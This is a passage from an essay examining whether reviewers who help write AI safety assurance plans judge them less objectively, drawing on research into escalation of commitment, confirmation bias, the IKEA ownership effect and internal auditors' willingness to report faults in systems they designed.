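Biased reading also differs from self-justification. A person who persists to save face knows that the project is in trouble, whereas a biased reader fails to notice how bad things are. Schultze and colleagues cite Edwards and Smith (1996), who found that evidence against people's views captures their attention, so they examine it more closely and find more faults in it. A diligent reviewer might spend a day on the statistics of an alarming test and ten minutes on those of a reassuring one, and colleagues would see only someone working hard. Telling the reviewer to be more careful could make the bias worse. Schultze and colleagues speculate that time pressure might reduce it, though they did not test the idea.

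Hearing objections early may not help either. In an experiment that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues published in 2010, participants read comments on their choice before any losses occurred. They added arguments to the positive comments and refuted the negative ones, and those who did this stuck with their choice longer once they began losing money. Reviewers who help write an assurance plan often discuss objections with the developer and agree on answers. If one of these objections comes up in a later test, they already have a reply, which may or may not be a good one.

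### Accepting a plan without having written it

People can read the evidence this way even if they did not make the first decision. In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin studied why managers leave failing new products on the market. They found that people who had not made the first decision also persisted if they already held favourable beliefs about the product. Participants who favoured the product gave less weight to new information that it was failing. Schultze and colleagues note that the design could not show whether participants discounted this information before deciding to continue or only afterwards.

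A new reviewer usually begins by reading the developer's explanation of which dangers are plausible and why the chosen tests would reveal them. If the explanation is persuasive, the reviewer starts with the same favourable beliefs as the people who wrote the plan. Under the preference explanation for escalation, the briefing means that more of the reviewers who inherit the plan would have chosen it themselves, so they behave more like those who did.

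Some reliance on earlier beliefs is correct, so two unbiased reviewers can still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a briefing gives one reviewer good reason to be 80% confident that a plan is adequate, which is odds of 4 to 1. A test then produces a result that is four times as likely if the plan is inadequate as if it is adequate. The odds fall to 1 to 1, so the reviewer should now be 50% confident. Another reviewer, who had no briefing and started at 50%, should fall to 20% after the same result.

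The briefed reviewer goes wrong by using the briefing twice, first to become confident in the plan and then to explain away the test result. If the reviewer treats the result as only twice as likely under an inadequate plan as under an adequate one, confidence falls to 67% instead of 50%. Other people can't easily distinguish this error from justified confidence unless the reviewer says, before seeing a result, how much it would count. The briefing may also deserve less trust than the reviewer gives it, because the developer chose which reasons to include.

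### Hazards the plan leaves out

The students in these experiments received a list of reports, usually labelled with the side each one supported. Reviewers have to come up with some of the questions themselves, and people do seem to search narrowly when they do this. Chris Hobbs, a safety engineer at BlackBerry QNX, described an informal demonstration in *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an episode of the podcast Embedded. He shows people the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks them to discover the rule behind it by proposing further numbers. The rule is only that each number must be larger than the one before. People try 12, 14 and 16, learn that all three fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. When they learn that it isn't, they try 18, 20 and 22. Some groups have got past 40 before somebody proposes 137 to be awkward and learns that it fits too.

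People playing this game have no reputation at stake in their guess, but they still search narrowly because they have one in mind, and trying numbers that fit it does not feel like taking sides. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read a plan starts with the guess that its list of dangers is roughly complete. Testing for every danger on the list can't show that others are missing. Reviewers can make this mistake without any commitment to the plan, so replacing a reviewer who helped write it does not prevent the mistake if the replacement reads the plan first.

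The standard example of a safety case with missing hazards is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod was lost in Afghanistan in September 2006, after air-to-air refuelling. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case in 2004–2005 and received a large amount of paper that declared the aircraft safe but missed obvious risks. The example is limited evidence of confirmation bias, because Haddon-Cave also blames reorganisation and budget cuts at the ministry, and hasty or careless work would have left out the same hazards.

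A plan can also omit a hazard because the people who wrote it didn't know about it. Hobbs describes a 2010 trial in which researchers sailed a ship into an area where they were jamming GPS, to test its navigation. The radar failed as well. Its manufacturer insisted that the radar did not use GPS, but the maker of one component had used GPS for timing. Nobody would have planned a test for this, and a reviewer with no attachment to the radar would have missed it too. Fresh reviewers help find missing hazards mainly if they know things that the people who wrote the plan don't.

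### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) that safety cases by their nature invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and are likely to overlook evidence of danger. Andrew Rae (2014) wrote in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that Leveson had also argued that regulators fall into the mindset of the people presenting the case when they should be acting as adversaries.

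Peter Ladkin, who teaches logic and works with safety assessors, disagreed. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) wanted to reserve the term "confirmation bias" for cases in which people act on a belief, experience the world as if it were true, and end up believing it more. Leveson (2014) correctly replied that psychologists do not define it that way. Ladkin's other arguments were stronger. He pointed out that assessors in civil aerospace read much the same documents as assessors in industries that require safety cases, and that some companies submit the same argument for the same equipment to both. If reading such arguments biases people, it should bias both groups.

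This is a good reply to the claim that safety cases are worse than other kinds of certification. It does not show that either group is unbiased. To support that claim, Ladkin relied on his experience of teaching students to assess arguments and of working with six to twelve professional assessors, among whom he had noticed no systematic bias. But in the experiments of Schultze and colleagues, the choosers differed from the inheritors by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, a difference nobody would notice by watching a colleague at work.

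Ladkin did worry about something closer to a reviewer's commitment. He wrote that people might accept a case because it is long and because dedicated, honest people put a huge amount of work into it. He considered this a real bias, but not confirmation bias. A reviewer who helped write the case has particular reason to feel it, having watched the work and done some of it.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who also defend safety cases, conceded more. In *Safety Cases*, they rejected some of Leveson's criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accepted that the risk of confirmation bias was credible. Their concession carries some weight because they work at the University of York, where much of the theory of safety cases originated. They also found very little systematic evidence that safety cases improve safety.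 The main study of this question relied on earlier publications and interviews with practitioners.

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, also accepted the point about bias, but answered that the British and Australian offshore regimes deal with it by having the regulator challenge each safety case rigorously. He knew both regimes well, having helped develop the British one and then been the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator, but he was also defending systems he had helped build. His answer works only if the regulator approaches the case differently from the people who wrote it, and a regulator who helped write it is at least somewhat less able to do so.

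Apart from the exchange about regulators and assessors, this debate is about people who write safety cases, so it should count for little as evidence about reviewers. A writer's job is to make the argument succeed, but a reviewer may not have that job and may even get credit for finding a flaw. Reviewers who are also co-authors are in between, because they do some of the writing before they review.

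### How the notation and the question affect the answer

If asking for proof of safety biases writers, asking differently might change what they include. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure. Engineers often use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim such as "the product is safe enough" into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs cautiously cited his own experiment as "some evidence" that this notation leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. This evidence concerns how people construct an argument rather than whether they approve it.

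QNX wrote six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, using both Goal Structuring Notation and a numerical notation that allows for doubt. Auditors accepted all of them. For the 2018 certification, QNX kept the diagrams but asked engineers to record every doubt they had about the system's safety, and then tried to eliminate those doubts. The engineers found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed.

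In one case, programmers had to publish automatic checks whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the safety team had asked whether they were following this rule. They said yes, and a spot check supported their answer. When the team instead asked whether anyone could think of a time they hadn't followed it, some admitted that they did not always repeat the checks after revising a change. They had worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

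QNX had no comparison group, and a seventh look at the same product might have found some of these problems anyway. The numerical notation also gave engineers a place to record doubts in the earlier years, but the problems stayed hidden. QNX kept its diagrams when it changed the question. Both facts suggest that the wording of the question mattered more than the notation. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) similarly expects more from changing how engineers develop safety cases than from inventing new notations. The most relevant detail for reviewers is that outside auditors, who had not written the six earlier cases, passed them all and missed the problems too.

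Hobbs also recommends that engineers write the argument before they look for evidence, so that they don't build it around whatever evidence they already have. The engineers then ask everyone with a stake in the decision whether the argument would convince them if the evidence existed. People typically ask for a few additions and then agree. This procedure protects the engineers against one form of confirmation bias, but it also gets reviewers to accept the argument before they see any results. If the argument omits a hazard, the search for evidence will probably omit it too.

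## Ownership effects: overvaluing work one has helped to make

Escalation of commitment requires a failing course of action and someone who feels responsible for choosing it. The ownership effect requires only a sense that the work is one's own, so a reviewer could overrate a plan before anything about it has gone wrong. For example, a reviewer who added three paragraphs to an assurance plan might overrate the whole document on first reading the finished version.

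If ownership matters, reviewers who helped write a plan should disagree with fresh reviewers about it from the start, and they should overrate sound plans as well as inadequate ones. Escalation alone would make the two groups disagree only after bad news about the plan arrived.

### Boxes, origami and Lego

The best-known experiments are about objects. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), who named the effect in *The IKEA Effect*, asked 52 people to bid for a plain black IKEA storage box, which some had just assembled and others had only inspected ready-made. The researchers then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Under this rule, people gain nothing by bidding more or less than the box is worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders bid $0.48.

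In a second experiment, people folded an origami crane or frog and bid $0.23 for it. Other people bid $0.05 for the same pieces, and $0.27 for cranes and frogs folded by experts. So the makers valued their own amateur work almost as highly as strangers valued expert work.

The makers may have wanted their origami as a keepsake while knowing it was nearly worthless, just as a reviewer could be fond of a plan and still judge it accurately. To test the keepsake explanation, Norton and colleagues had another 14 students fold cranes, bid for them, and estimate what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid $0.19 and estimated $0.21, which suggests that they misjudged what the cranes were worth to others. But 14 people is a small sample, and the students may have guessed other people's tastes from their own.

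The researchers also tested whether people have to finish the work to overvalue it. Paired participants received different Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces, then made sealed bids for their own set and their partner's.

| What participants did before bidding | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received a finished set | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

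Only the builders whose sets were still intact bid significantly more for their own set. In a final experiment with 39 people, those who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues concluded that effort makes people value a product more only if they complete it. The box experiment is weaker evidence than the Lego experiment, because an unfinished box still needs work and there was no group that built nothing.

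The researchers assigned the objects, so these results can't be explained by people already preferring them, though such a preference could explain why people persist with plans they chose. If completion matters for documents too, a reviewer should become more attached when the two sides agree on a final version, and a reviewer who commented on an early draft and then left should be less attached.

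### How well the effect has held up

*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) replicated the finding that people pay more for products they assemble, and identified a feeling of ownership as a reason. The broadest review, a meta-analysis in Pelled's *When labor leads to persuasion* (2023), covers 55 studies with 5,454 participants. In the 45 studies that measured how highly people valued a product, making or designing it raised their valuation by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. Pelled also found signs that weak results had gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.38, which would put the average maker's valuation above about 65% of non-makers' valuations.

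Owning something one did not make has a less reliable effect. *Impact of ownership on liking and value* reports replications of three earlier experiments on ownership. In one of the original experiments, owners' and buyers' prices differed by 0.99 standard deviations, but in the replications they differed by 0.10 or less. A reviewer who inherits responsibility for a plan may therefore be less prone to overrate it than one who worked on it.

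### Advertisements, theories and health advice

People can disagree about whether a plan is any good, as they can about an advertisement, more than they can about a storage box. *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias* (Pfeffer, 1998) reports an experiment in which business students rated an advertisement more highly the more they had been involved in supervising its production. According to Buell's (1997) article for Stanford's business school, 282 students signed up to play managers or subordinates designing a wristwatch advertisement, but all of them played managers. Those who felt more involved and in control also rated their own managerial ability and their subordinate more favourably.

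This experiment is especially useful because everyone judged the same advertisement. When a reviewer helps with a real plan and then praises it, the help may have made the plan better. In the experiment, the extra involvement had not improved the advertisement, so the higher ratings must have been due to bias.

Observers who took no part also thought the advertisement was better if they believed someone had supervised it more closely. A fresh reviewer who learns that an experienced evaluator helped write a plan could make the same mistake. Comparing co-authors with fresh reviewers would then understate how much the co-authors overrate the plan, because both groups would overrate it.

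*Creative Contribution, Psychological Ownership, and Willingness to Invest* (Mahaney, Schweitzer and Gillier, 2020) studied people whose job is closer to a reviewer's. The researchers showed 168 innovation managers an employee's idea for a video game and asked some of them to contribute further ideas. The contributors felt more ownership and scored higher on a willingness-to-invest scale that included how successful they expected the game to be. A second experiment, with 210 managers and an idea for a bicycle gadget, gave the same result. However, the contributors may have judged the idea with their own additions included, and some of those additions may have been good.

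*The SPOT Effect* (Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides, 2017) tested whether people favour a theory they are told is theirs, even when they did not help to produce it. Participants read a theory about which of two imaginary alien species preyed on the other, then rated how likely it was to be true after each new piece of evidence. The experimenters told some participants that the theory was their own. For the others, they attributed it to someone called Alex or to nobody. Participants thought the theory more likely to be true when it was supposedly theirs.

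Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) quotes effects of 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations across the three experiments. Christian Jarrett, writing for the British Psychological Society, thought such a modest bias probably had limited practical importance. Failed replications of other ownership experiments are another reason to be cautious about an effect that depends on labelling a theory as the participant's own. But a reviewer who has spent weeks on a plan has a much stronger connection to it than these participants had to their theory.

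Pelled also ran three experiments on documents. Some participants put the jumbled parts of a short text about sunscreen or flossing into the right order, while others only read the finished text. In the first two experiments, both with students, the assemblers put a higher price on the editing work but did not rate the text any higher than the readers did, and in the first they rated it slightly lower. The third experiment used a more representative sample of 534 people and placed the text on a mock health website. The assemblers rated this text more highly than the readers did, although the averages were close. They were not significantly more likely to agree with its message overall.

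These experiments suggest that people can overvalue the work they put into a document without overrating its content. A reviewer might therefore resent losing months of work but still see that the argument fails. Even then, the reviewer might not reject it, as Siqueira and Lucena's study of promotions suggests.

### Accepting additions and resisting cuts

Someone who feels ownership of an idea may still welcome some changes to it. *Blind in one eye* (Baer and Brown, 2012) reports two experiments in which feelings of ownership made people more willing to adopt suggestions that expanded an idea and less willing to adopt suggestions that shrank it. Cuts gave people a sense of personal loss, which made them feel bad.

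If reviewers behave like this, how lenient they are will depend on what is wrong with the plan. A co-author might readily accept that the plan misses a hazard once somebody points it out, because the fix is to add something, such as another risk model and a few more tests. A false premise may be harder to accept, because it has to be cut, possibly along with everything that rests on it. Barrett and colleagues' objection to the main premise of DeepMind's safety case called for a cut of this kind.

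Suppose a critic shows that one of a plan's six tests does not measure the dangerous ability it is meant to. A reviewer who feels ownership may propose a seventh test and keep the faulty one. The plan then looks more thorough, but a good score on the faulty test will still reassure people. Someone looking for signs of ownership could therefore check whether a reviewer's past recommendations ever removed anything. However, Baer and Brown studied people deciding whether to change their ideas, whereas a reviewer who has to reject a plan outright can't avoid the loss by adding to it.

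### How much contribution is enough

Many reviewers supply only a few lines of a plan, and it is unclear whether this is enough to bias them. In Pelled's meta-analysis, the contribution that took the least effort was pressing a button to have a machine print an object. The seven studies of this kind found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the rest. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect of pressing the button could be zero or as large as the effect of making something in other ways.

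A reviewer who fills in a developer's template makes fewer choices than one who designs a test. Among digital products, Pelled found an effect of 0.63 when people could customise the product and 0.29 when they could not, though this difference could be due to chance. *Exploring IKEA effect in self-expressive mass customization* found in two experiments with 393 consumers that people valued a product more if they had more options when designing it. But across Pelled's full set of studies, the effect was almost the same for products that people customised (0.58) and those they did not (0.56). In the sunscreen experiment, assembling the text no longer affected how much people valued the editing when they could also choose the website's colours. Having choices may therefore matter less than whether people care about those choices.

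The managers studied by Mahaney and colleagues only answered a few questions about the idea, but this was enough to make them feel more ownership of it. Those who did not think they had contributed much were less willing to invest. A reviewer whose one-sentence suggestion became the plan's central test may therefore be more attached to the plan than one who corrected the wording on every page.

Mahaney and colleagues also found that managers felt more ownership after contributing to a short, incomplete description of the gadget than after contributing to a detailed one. This need not contradict the experiments with unfinished boxes, because the box builders had to abandon their task, whereas the managers completed theirs and had more to add when the idea was incomplete. A reviewer who joins while the plan is still a sketch can prevent more mistakes, but may also become more attached to the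 result.

Sharing the work probably weakens the effect. Norton and colleagues suggested that joint projects, such as the Linux operating system, spread ownership among the contributors and so reduce each person's liking for the result, though they did not test this. In Pfeffer's experiment, describing people as a team leader and team members, rather than a supervisor and subordinates, reduced the tendency to overrate the advertisement. Gray, Knight and Baer, in *On the emergence of collective psychological ownership in new creative teams*, start from the observation that people who join a team to develop someone else's idea initially feel less ownership of it than the person who thought of it. Reviewers usually join a developer's plan in this way, so they may feel little attachment to it at first and become more attached as they work.

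Removing a reviewer's name from the plan might not stop them from overvaluing it. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* argues that people value things more because they feel like owners, whether or not they legally own them. To test this, the researchers had some participants keep a chocolate bar with them for about half an hour before saying what it was worth. A reviewer who has worked with a plan for months may feel that it is partly theirs even if the developer is its only official author.

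### Authors who know where the plan is weak

There is also a good argument that authors should be the harshest judges of their own plans. They know which test they chose because a better one would have taken too long, and which premise they meant to check but never did, while a fresh reviewer sees only the finished document. METR's staff, for example, had to fit their advice on gpt-oss-120b to OpenAI's schedule. They could presumably have named tests they would have requested with more time, which an outsider would have had to think of independently. Authors have this advantage only with compromises they knew they were making, not with hazards they never thought of.

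The experiments offer little support for the idea that knowing the flaws in their work makes authors judge it strictly. The students in Pelled's first experiment rated the text they had assembled slightly lower than readers did, but they may just have been frustrated, because the task accepted only one order of the parts even though others were arguably grammatical. The origami makers had presumably seen every crooked fold as they made it, yet they still bid almost as much for their own work as strangers bid for origami made by experts. They were beginners, however, and an experienced evaluator may be better at recognising poor work.

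A reviewer who helped write a plan can notice a flaw and still not reject the plan. Suppose a plan has a flaw that should disqualify it. A co-author has an 80% chance of noticing the flaw and, after noticing it, a 60% chance of rejecting the plan. For a fresh reviewer, those chances are 50% and 90%. The co-author rejects the plan 48% of the time and the fresh reviewer 45% of the time, so the co-author is slightly more useful despite being more lenient. If the co-author's chance of rejecting the plan after noticing the flaw falls to 50%, the co-author rejects it only 40% of the time, and the fresh reviewer does better.

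Most of the ownership experiments measured how highly people valued the work as a whole, so they can't show whether makers overlooked its flaws or noticed them and thought them unimportant. The QNX programmers who sometimes skipped their repeat checks did notice the lapse, but thought it too minor to report.

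## Audit studies: auditors judging systems and decisions of their own

A reviewer may report favourably on a flawed plan because they missed the flaw or because they saw it and kept quiet. Research on internal auditors helps to separate these two failures, and most of its participants are working professionals. Internal auditors are employees who check their own organisation's procedures. The Chartered IIA, a British professional body, describes their job as giving independent and objective assurance about how well the organisation manages its risks. They sometimes check procedures they helped to design, much as a reviewer does when assessing an assurance plan they helped write.

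### Why auditors help to design controls

Much of an internal auditor's work concerns controls, which are rules and routines that prevent or catch errors. For example, a company might not let the person who approves a payment also record it in the accounts. Ramamoorti (2003), in *Internal Auditing*, traces how the job grew from checking controls to advising on them. In the 1940s, internal auditors often assisted the external auditors, who check a company's accounts from outside, or did routine work such as bank reconciliations. By 1978, they were expected under their professional standards to offer recommendations and counsel as well as appraisals. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, added consulting to its definition of the job in 1999, according to de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2011), in *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*.

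Companies have good reasons to ask auditors for help with new systems. An auditor who has seen a control fail in one department can warn another before it builds in the same weakness. Burt (2014), in *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, reports the IIA's view that daily contact with an organisation helps auditors discover problems. He also predicts that employees will tell an internal auditor more about weaknesses than they would tell an external one. Employees of an AI company might likewise tell an embedded evaluator about a doubtful test.

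Professional rules have long distinguished giving advice from making decisions. Haron (1996), in *Internal and External Auditors*, quotes a 1989 IIA standard which presumed that auditors lose objectivity if they design, install or operate a system. A British guideline of 1990 was more permissive. Under it, companies should consult their auditors about significant changes to controls, and this need not prejudice a later review. But auditors should not let their objectivity suffer when reviewing an activity for which they had held authority or responsibility. By that test, a reviewer's objectivity may suffer if they choose the tests or sign the plan, but is unlikely to if they only comment on a draft.

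In 2004 the IIA drew finer distinctions between auditors' roles in enterprise risk management, in which an organisation handles all its risks under one system. Its list, which De Zwaan and colleagues reproduce, makes evaluating that system a core part of an auditor's job. With safeguards, auditors may also coach managers, develop the framework and write the risk strategy for the board to approve. They should not impose procedures, decide how to respond to risks or be accountable for managing them. So an auditor may write a document for somebody else to approve, but Burt notes that professional standards do not let an auditor design a control and then evaluate it. Internal Auditor's *On the Frontlines Independence and Objectivity in Auditing* still treats auditing one's own previous work as a threat to objectivity.

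Auditors sometimes take on the work these rules warn about. Haron cites a 1989 survey in which internal audit departments spent an average of 14.2% of their staff time developing systems. In a 2005 survey with mostly North American respondents, internal audit had primary responsibility for enterprise risk management in 36% of organisations. The Australian auditors whom de Zwaan and colleagues surveyed in 2007 reported only limited responsibility for most of the forbidden tasks. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (total), their responsibility for imposing risk procedures averaged 1.97.

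### Memory of a system one has worked on

If people remember the strengths of their own designs better than the weaknesses, an auditor who designed a system could give an honest but much too favourable account of it. Plumlee (1985), in *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors*, examined this possibility by studying auditors' memory and judgement after they had designed a control system. De Zwaan and colleagues cite Plumlee among their reasons for expecting consulting work to threaten objectivity. Church and Schneider (1992), in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, also examined whether designing controls impairs an auditor's objectivity.

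Working on something can also improve a person's memory of its faults. Kopp and Bierstaker (2006), in *Auditors' memory of internal control information*, compared two groups of audit seniors, the experienced staff who supervise an audit's day-to-day work. One group filled in a questionnaire about a system's controls, and the other reviewed one that somebody else had filled in. Those who filled in the questionnaire remembered significantly more about both the strengths and the weaknesses of the controls. They also rated the risk that the controls would fail about as high as managers in their firm did.

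This result counts against the idea that involvement always makes people worse judges. But the seniors had described a system they did not design, so an unfavourable answer did not reflect badly on them. They are more like a reviewer who works through a developer's plan and writes an analysis of it than one who helps write the plan. A second reviewer who only reads that analysis may remember less about the plan's weaknesses, despite having no reason to defend the plan.

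A reviewer who helped write a plan could both remember it better and be motivated to defend it. To find out which matters more, an experimenter would have to vary the two separately. Some auditors could design a control, others could document a control designed by a colleague, and a third group could read the finished documents. If the designers remembered as many weaknesses as the documenters but judged the system more leniently, forgetting would not explain their leniency.

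### Keeping to an earlier decision

Brody and Kaplan (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment among Internal Auditors*, tested whether practising internal auditors persist with a budgeting decision they have already made. Some of the auditors made an initial decision and later a final one, while others made only the final decision. Those who had made the initial decision tended to keep to it, and their final decisions differed from the other group's.

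The auditors may have forgotten facts that counted against their first choice, or remembered them but given them less weight. Schultze and colleagues found that students weighed facts unevenly in this way. A memory test alone could not show which happened, because someone can remember every fact about a budget and still not notice that two of them together make it unworkable.

Brody and Kaplan's study matters mainly because its participants were professionals. Several attempts to repeat Staw's original investment experiment with students and members of the public failed, so the whole effect might have come from people who did not take an imaginary company very seriously. Practising auditors have more experience weighing financial information, and an earlier decision still influenced them.

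The cause is less clear. Like Staw's students, the auditors may have kept preferring the option they chose first. They may also have started from the first figure and adjusted it too little. Neither explanation requires anyone to be protecting a reputation. A difference between the groups also doesn't show which group decided better, because it is sensible to stick to a sound first decision.

Auditors may also be more guarded when their job is to assess a system than when a researcher asks them to allocate money. However, a reviewer who helped choose the tests in an assurance plan has made roughly the kind of decision Brody and Kaplan studied, and has usually spent far longer on it.

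### Knowing about a fault and not reporting it

De Zwaan and colleagues studied what happens after an auditor learns of a fault. They sent a questionnaire to 300 certified internal auditors in Australia and received 117 replies. The respondents had worked as internal auditors for an average of 12.6 years, and 88% had also been managers.

They read about Tim, the chief internal auditor of an invented construction company. One of Tim's staff discovers that the risk procedures for contract specifications have broken down. The breakdown is serious and will have long-term consequences, but the external auditors are less likely to discover it because it is not financial. Company policy requires Tim to prepare a special report for the audit committee, the board members who oversee auditing, but Tim could fix the procedures quietly instead. The breakdown could affect the performance assessments of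 the people involved.

In the high-involvement version, Tim had championed the risk system from the start and still ran most of its workshops. He had told the company's risk officer which kinds of procedures to adopt and insisted on several cheaper ones. In the low-involvement version, one of Tim's evaluation reports had helped the risk manager identify suitable procedures, but the risk manager and the general manager made the final decisions. Respondents rated how likely Tim was to report the breakdown, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely). The researchers also varied how strong the audit committee was and how closely it worked with Tim.

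| | High involvement | Low involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger audit committee | 5.32 | 7.11 |
| Weaker audit committee | 5.06 | 7.30 |
| Overall | 5.17 | 7.19 |

(The article's text swaps the two overall averages, but its table and its conclusion agree that high involvement lowered the rating.)

The gap of 2.02 points is large, at about 0.95 standard deviations. When Tim had been heavily involved, respondents thought he was about as likely to hide the breakdown as to report it. Their ratings also varied more (a standard deviation of 2.55, compared with 1.68 when he had been less involved), so a good number of them presumably still expected him to follow the policy.

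In every version of the story, Tim knows about the breakdown because somebody else finds it. The experiment therefore concerns only whether he reports it, and can't show whether his involvement would have made him slower to find it himself.

In the low-involvement version, Tim's report had influenced the choice of procedures, much as a reviewer's comments on a draft influence an assurance plan. Respondents still thought he would probably report the fault. The experiment therefore compares an adviser with someone who made the decisions. It had no version in which Tim played no part in the design, so it leaves open whether advice alone makes an auditor slightly less likely to report a fault.

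The high-involvement version also changed several things at once. Tim had directed the work, was still helping to run the system, and had pushed for cheaper procedures. Reporting the breakdown would show that he had saved money in the wrong place, which is more embarrassing than an ordinary mistake. A reviewer who had argued unsuccessfully for more expensive tests would have much less to hide.

### What the auditors thought Tim would do

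De Zwaan and colleagues asked respondents to predict the behaviour of Tim, a fictional colleague, because people tend to answer sensitive questions more honestly when the questions are about someone else. This is reasonable, but the study did not observe anyone concealing a fault. In their working paper, *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (2009), the researchers had written that involvement affects auditors' willingness to report. In the published abstract, they wrote that it affects perceptions of that willingness, and in the article they listed as a limitation that they had not tested actual objectivity.

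The respondents' training may also have influenced their answers. The IIA had published its list of unsuitable roles about three years before the survey, and the heavily involved Tim was imposing procedures and taking decisions on risk responses, both of which are on the list. Some respondents may have recognised the breach and concluded that Tim was the sort of auditor who breaks rules. The opposite bias is also possible. Everyone in the sample was a certified member of the IIA, and De Zwaan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that membership promotes objectivity, so the respondents may have had higher standards than other internal auditors and expected the same of Tim.

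The researchers had expected a strong audit committee to make Tim more willing to report, but it made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.93). Respondents did notice how the committees differed, rating the strength of the stronger one at 7.72 and the weaker one at 4.33. But they doubted that either would discover the breakdown unaided, rating the likelihood at 3.83 for the stronger committee and 3.32 for the weaker one. An auditor has little reason to fear being caught by a committee that is unlikely to find the fault. Another possible explanation is that a strong committee would both support Tim and judge his failure more harshly, and these effects may have cancelled out, but the researchers thought this unlikely.

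Rittenberg (1977), as described by Haron, found nearly the reverse when studying whether internal auditors could help design computer systems without losing their independence. Organisational factors, such as the seniority of the person the auditors reported to, rated highest in importance, while whether the same auditors worked on both the design and the later audit rated low. If that ranking is right, companies can safely let auditors help with design as long as the auditors report to someone senior enough. Both this ranking and the predictions about Tim reflect beliefs about what protects objectivity, so neither is evidence that the other is wrong. The profession's opinion may have changed in the three decades between them.

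### Calling a fault minor

Auditors can also report a fault but understate how serious it is. A committed reviewer could easily do this while remaining more or less honest. For example, the reviewer could list a missing test as future work when it should have been a reason to reject the plan.

American companies call their most serious control problems "material weaknesses", so researchers can check how auditors classify problems. Burt cites two studies with conflicting results. In an experiment by Stefaniak and colleagues (2012), internal auditors were less lenient than external auditors in judging how serious a problem was. Bedard and Graham (2011) studied records of real control problems and found that internal auditors were typically more lenient.

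Haron matched 64 internal auditors with 64 external auditors and had them use completed questionnaires to rate the controls of a payroll system that belonged to neither group. The two groups gave similar ratings. The external auditors were slightly more favourable, but the difference was not statistically significant. Internal auditors therefore do not seem to be more lenient in general, and the leniency that Bedard and Graham found may come from some connection to the particular company or system.

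That connection need not be authorship. Internal auditors also depend on the company for a salary, know the people responsible for the problem they are rating and may want to spare the company bad publicity. None of the three comparisons separated auditors who had helped to design the controls from colleagues in the same department who had not. That comparison would be much more informative about co-author reviewers than any comparison of internal with external auditors.

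A newer experiment suggests that the type of fault also matters. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors were less likely to classify a problem with the "tone at the top", meaning the example set by senior managers, as a material weakness than a problem with a specific process. They may have been reluctant to criticise their superiors, or found a general problem harder to define. The experiment did not concern the auditors' own work, but a false premise in an assurance plan is also a general problem, unlike a single broken test. If the same tendency holds for plans, even reviewers with no stake in a plan would underrate a false premise, and a researcher could mistake this for commitment.

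### From auditors to reviewers of assurance plans

A rough calculation shows how much reluctance to report could matter. If Tim's ratings are treated as probabilities, with 1 meaning 0% and 9 meaning 100%, the low-involvement Tim reports a known fault 77% of the time and the high-involvement Tim 52% of the time. This conversion is generous, because the scale runs only from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely".

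Suppose that reviewers behave the same way, and that a fresh reviewer notices half of the disqualifying flaws in a plan. The fresh reviewer would then report 39% of all such flaws, and a co-author would have to notice about 74% to report as many. Kopp and Bierstaker give some reason to think that people who have worked through a system remember its weaknesses better, but a difference that large would be surprising.

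The true reporting gap for reviewers could be smaller. Tim's employer assesses his performance and could hold the breakdown against him, whereas a reviewer at a government institute does not depend on the developer for promotion. Some reviewers also publish their conclusions and may fear that an outsider will later find a flaw they kept quiet about, which Tim had little reason to worry about.

Other differences suggest a larger gap. In the story, Tim had a serious breakdown to report and a written policy requiring him to report it, so he could stay silent only by breaking a rule. A reviewer who starts to doubt a plan usually has neither. The reviewer must first decide whether the doubt amounts to a disqualifying flaw, and can privately resolve it in the plan's favour without feeling dishonest. Brody and Kaplan's auditors, who tended to keep to an earlier budgeting decision, may be the better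 guide to this situation.

Professional training does not seem to stop people from being influenced by their own earlier decisions, and experienced auditors seem to expect colleagues to hide faults in systems they have run. The first conclusion is based on one budgeting task from the 1990s, and the second on predictions about an imaginary man. The evidence would be stronger if the auditors had judged real systems they had spent months designing, but a company would probably not let researchers plant faults in its controls for such a study.

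Tim's other option, fixing the procedures quietly, deserves more attention than outright concealment because a conscientious reviewer might choose it. A reviewer who finds a gap in an agreed plan they helped write can ask the developer to add a test and never record that the plan was inadequate. The system may end up as safe as if the reviewer had reported the gap, but people who had already relied on the old plan and other developers who had copied the same template would not learn of the gap.

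## Drug regulators who plan trials and analyses with applicants

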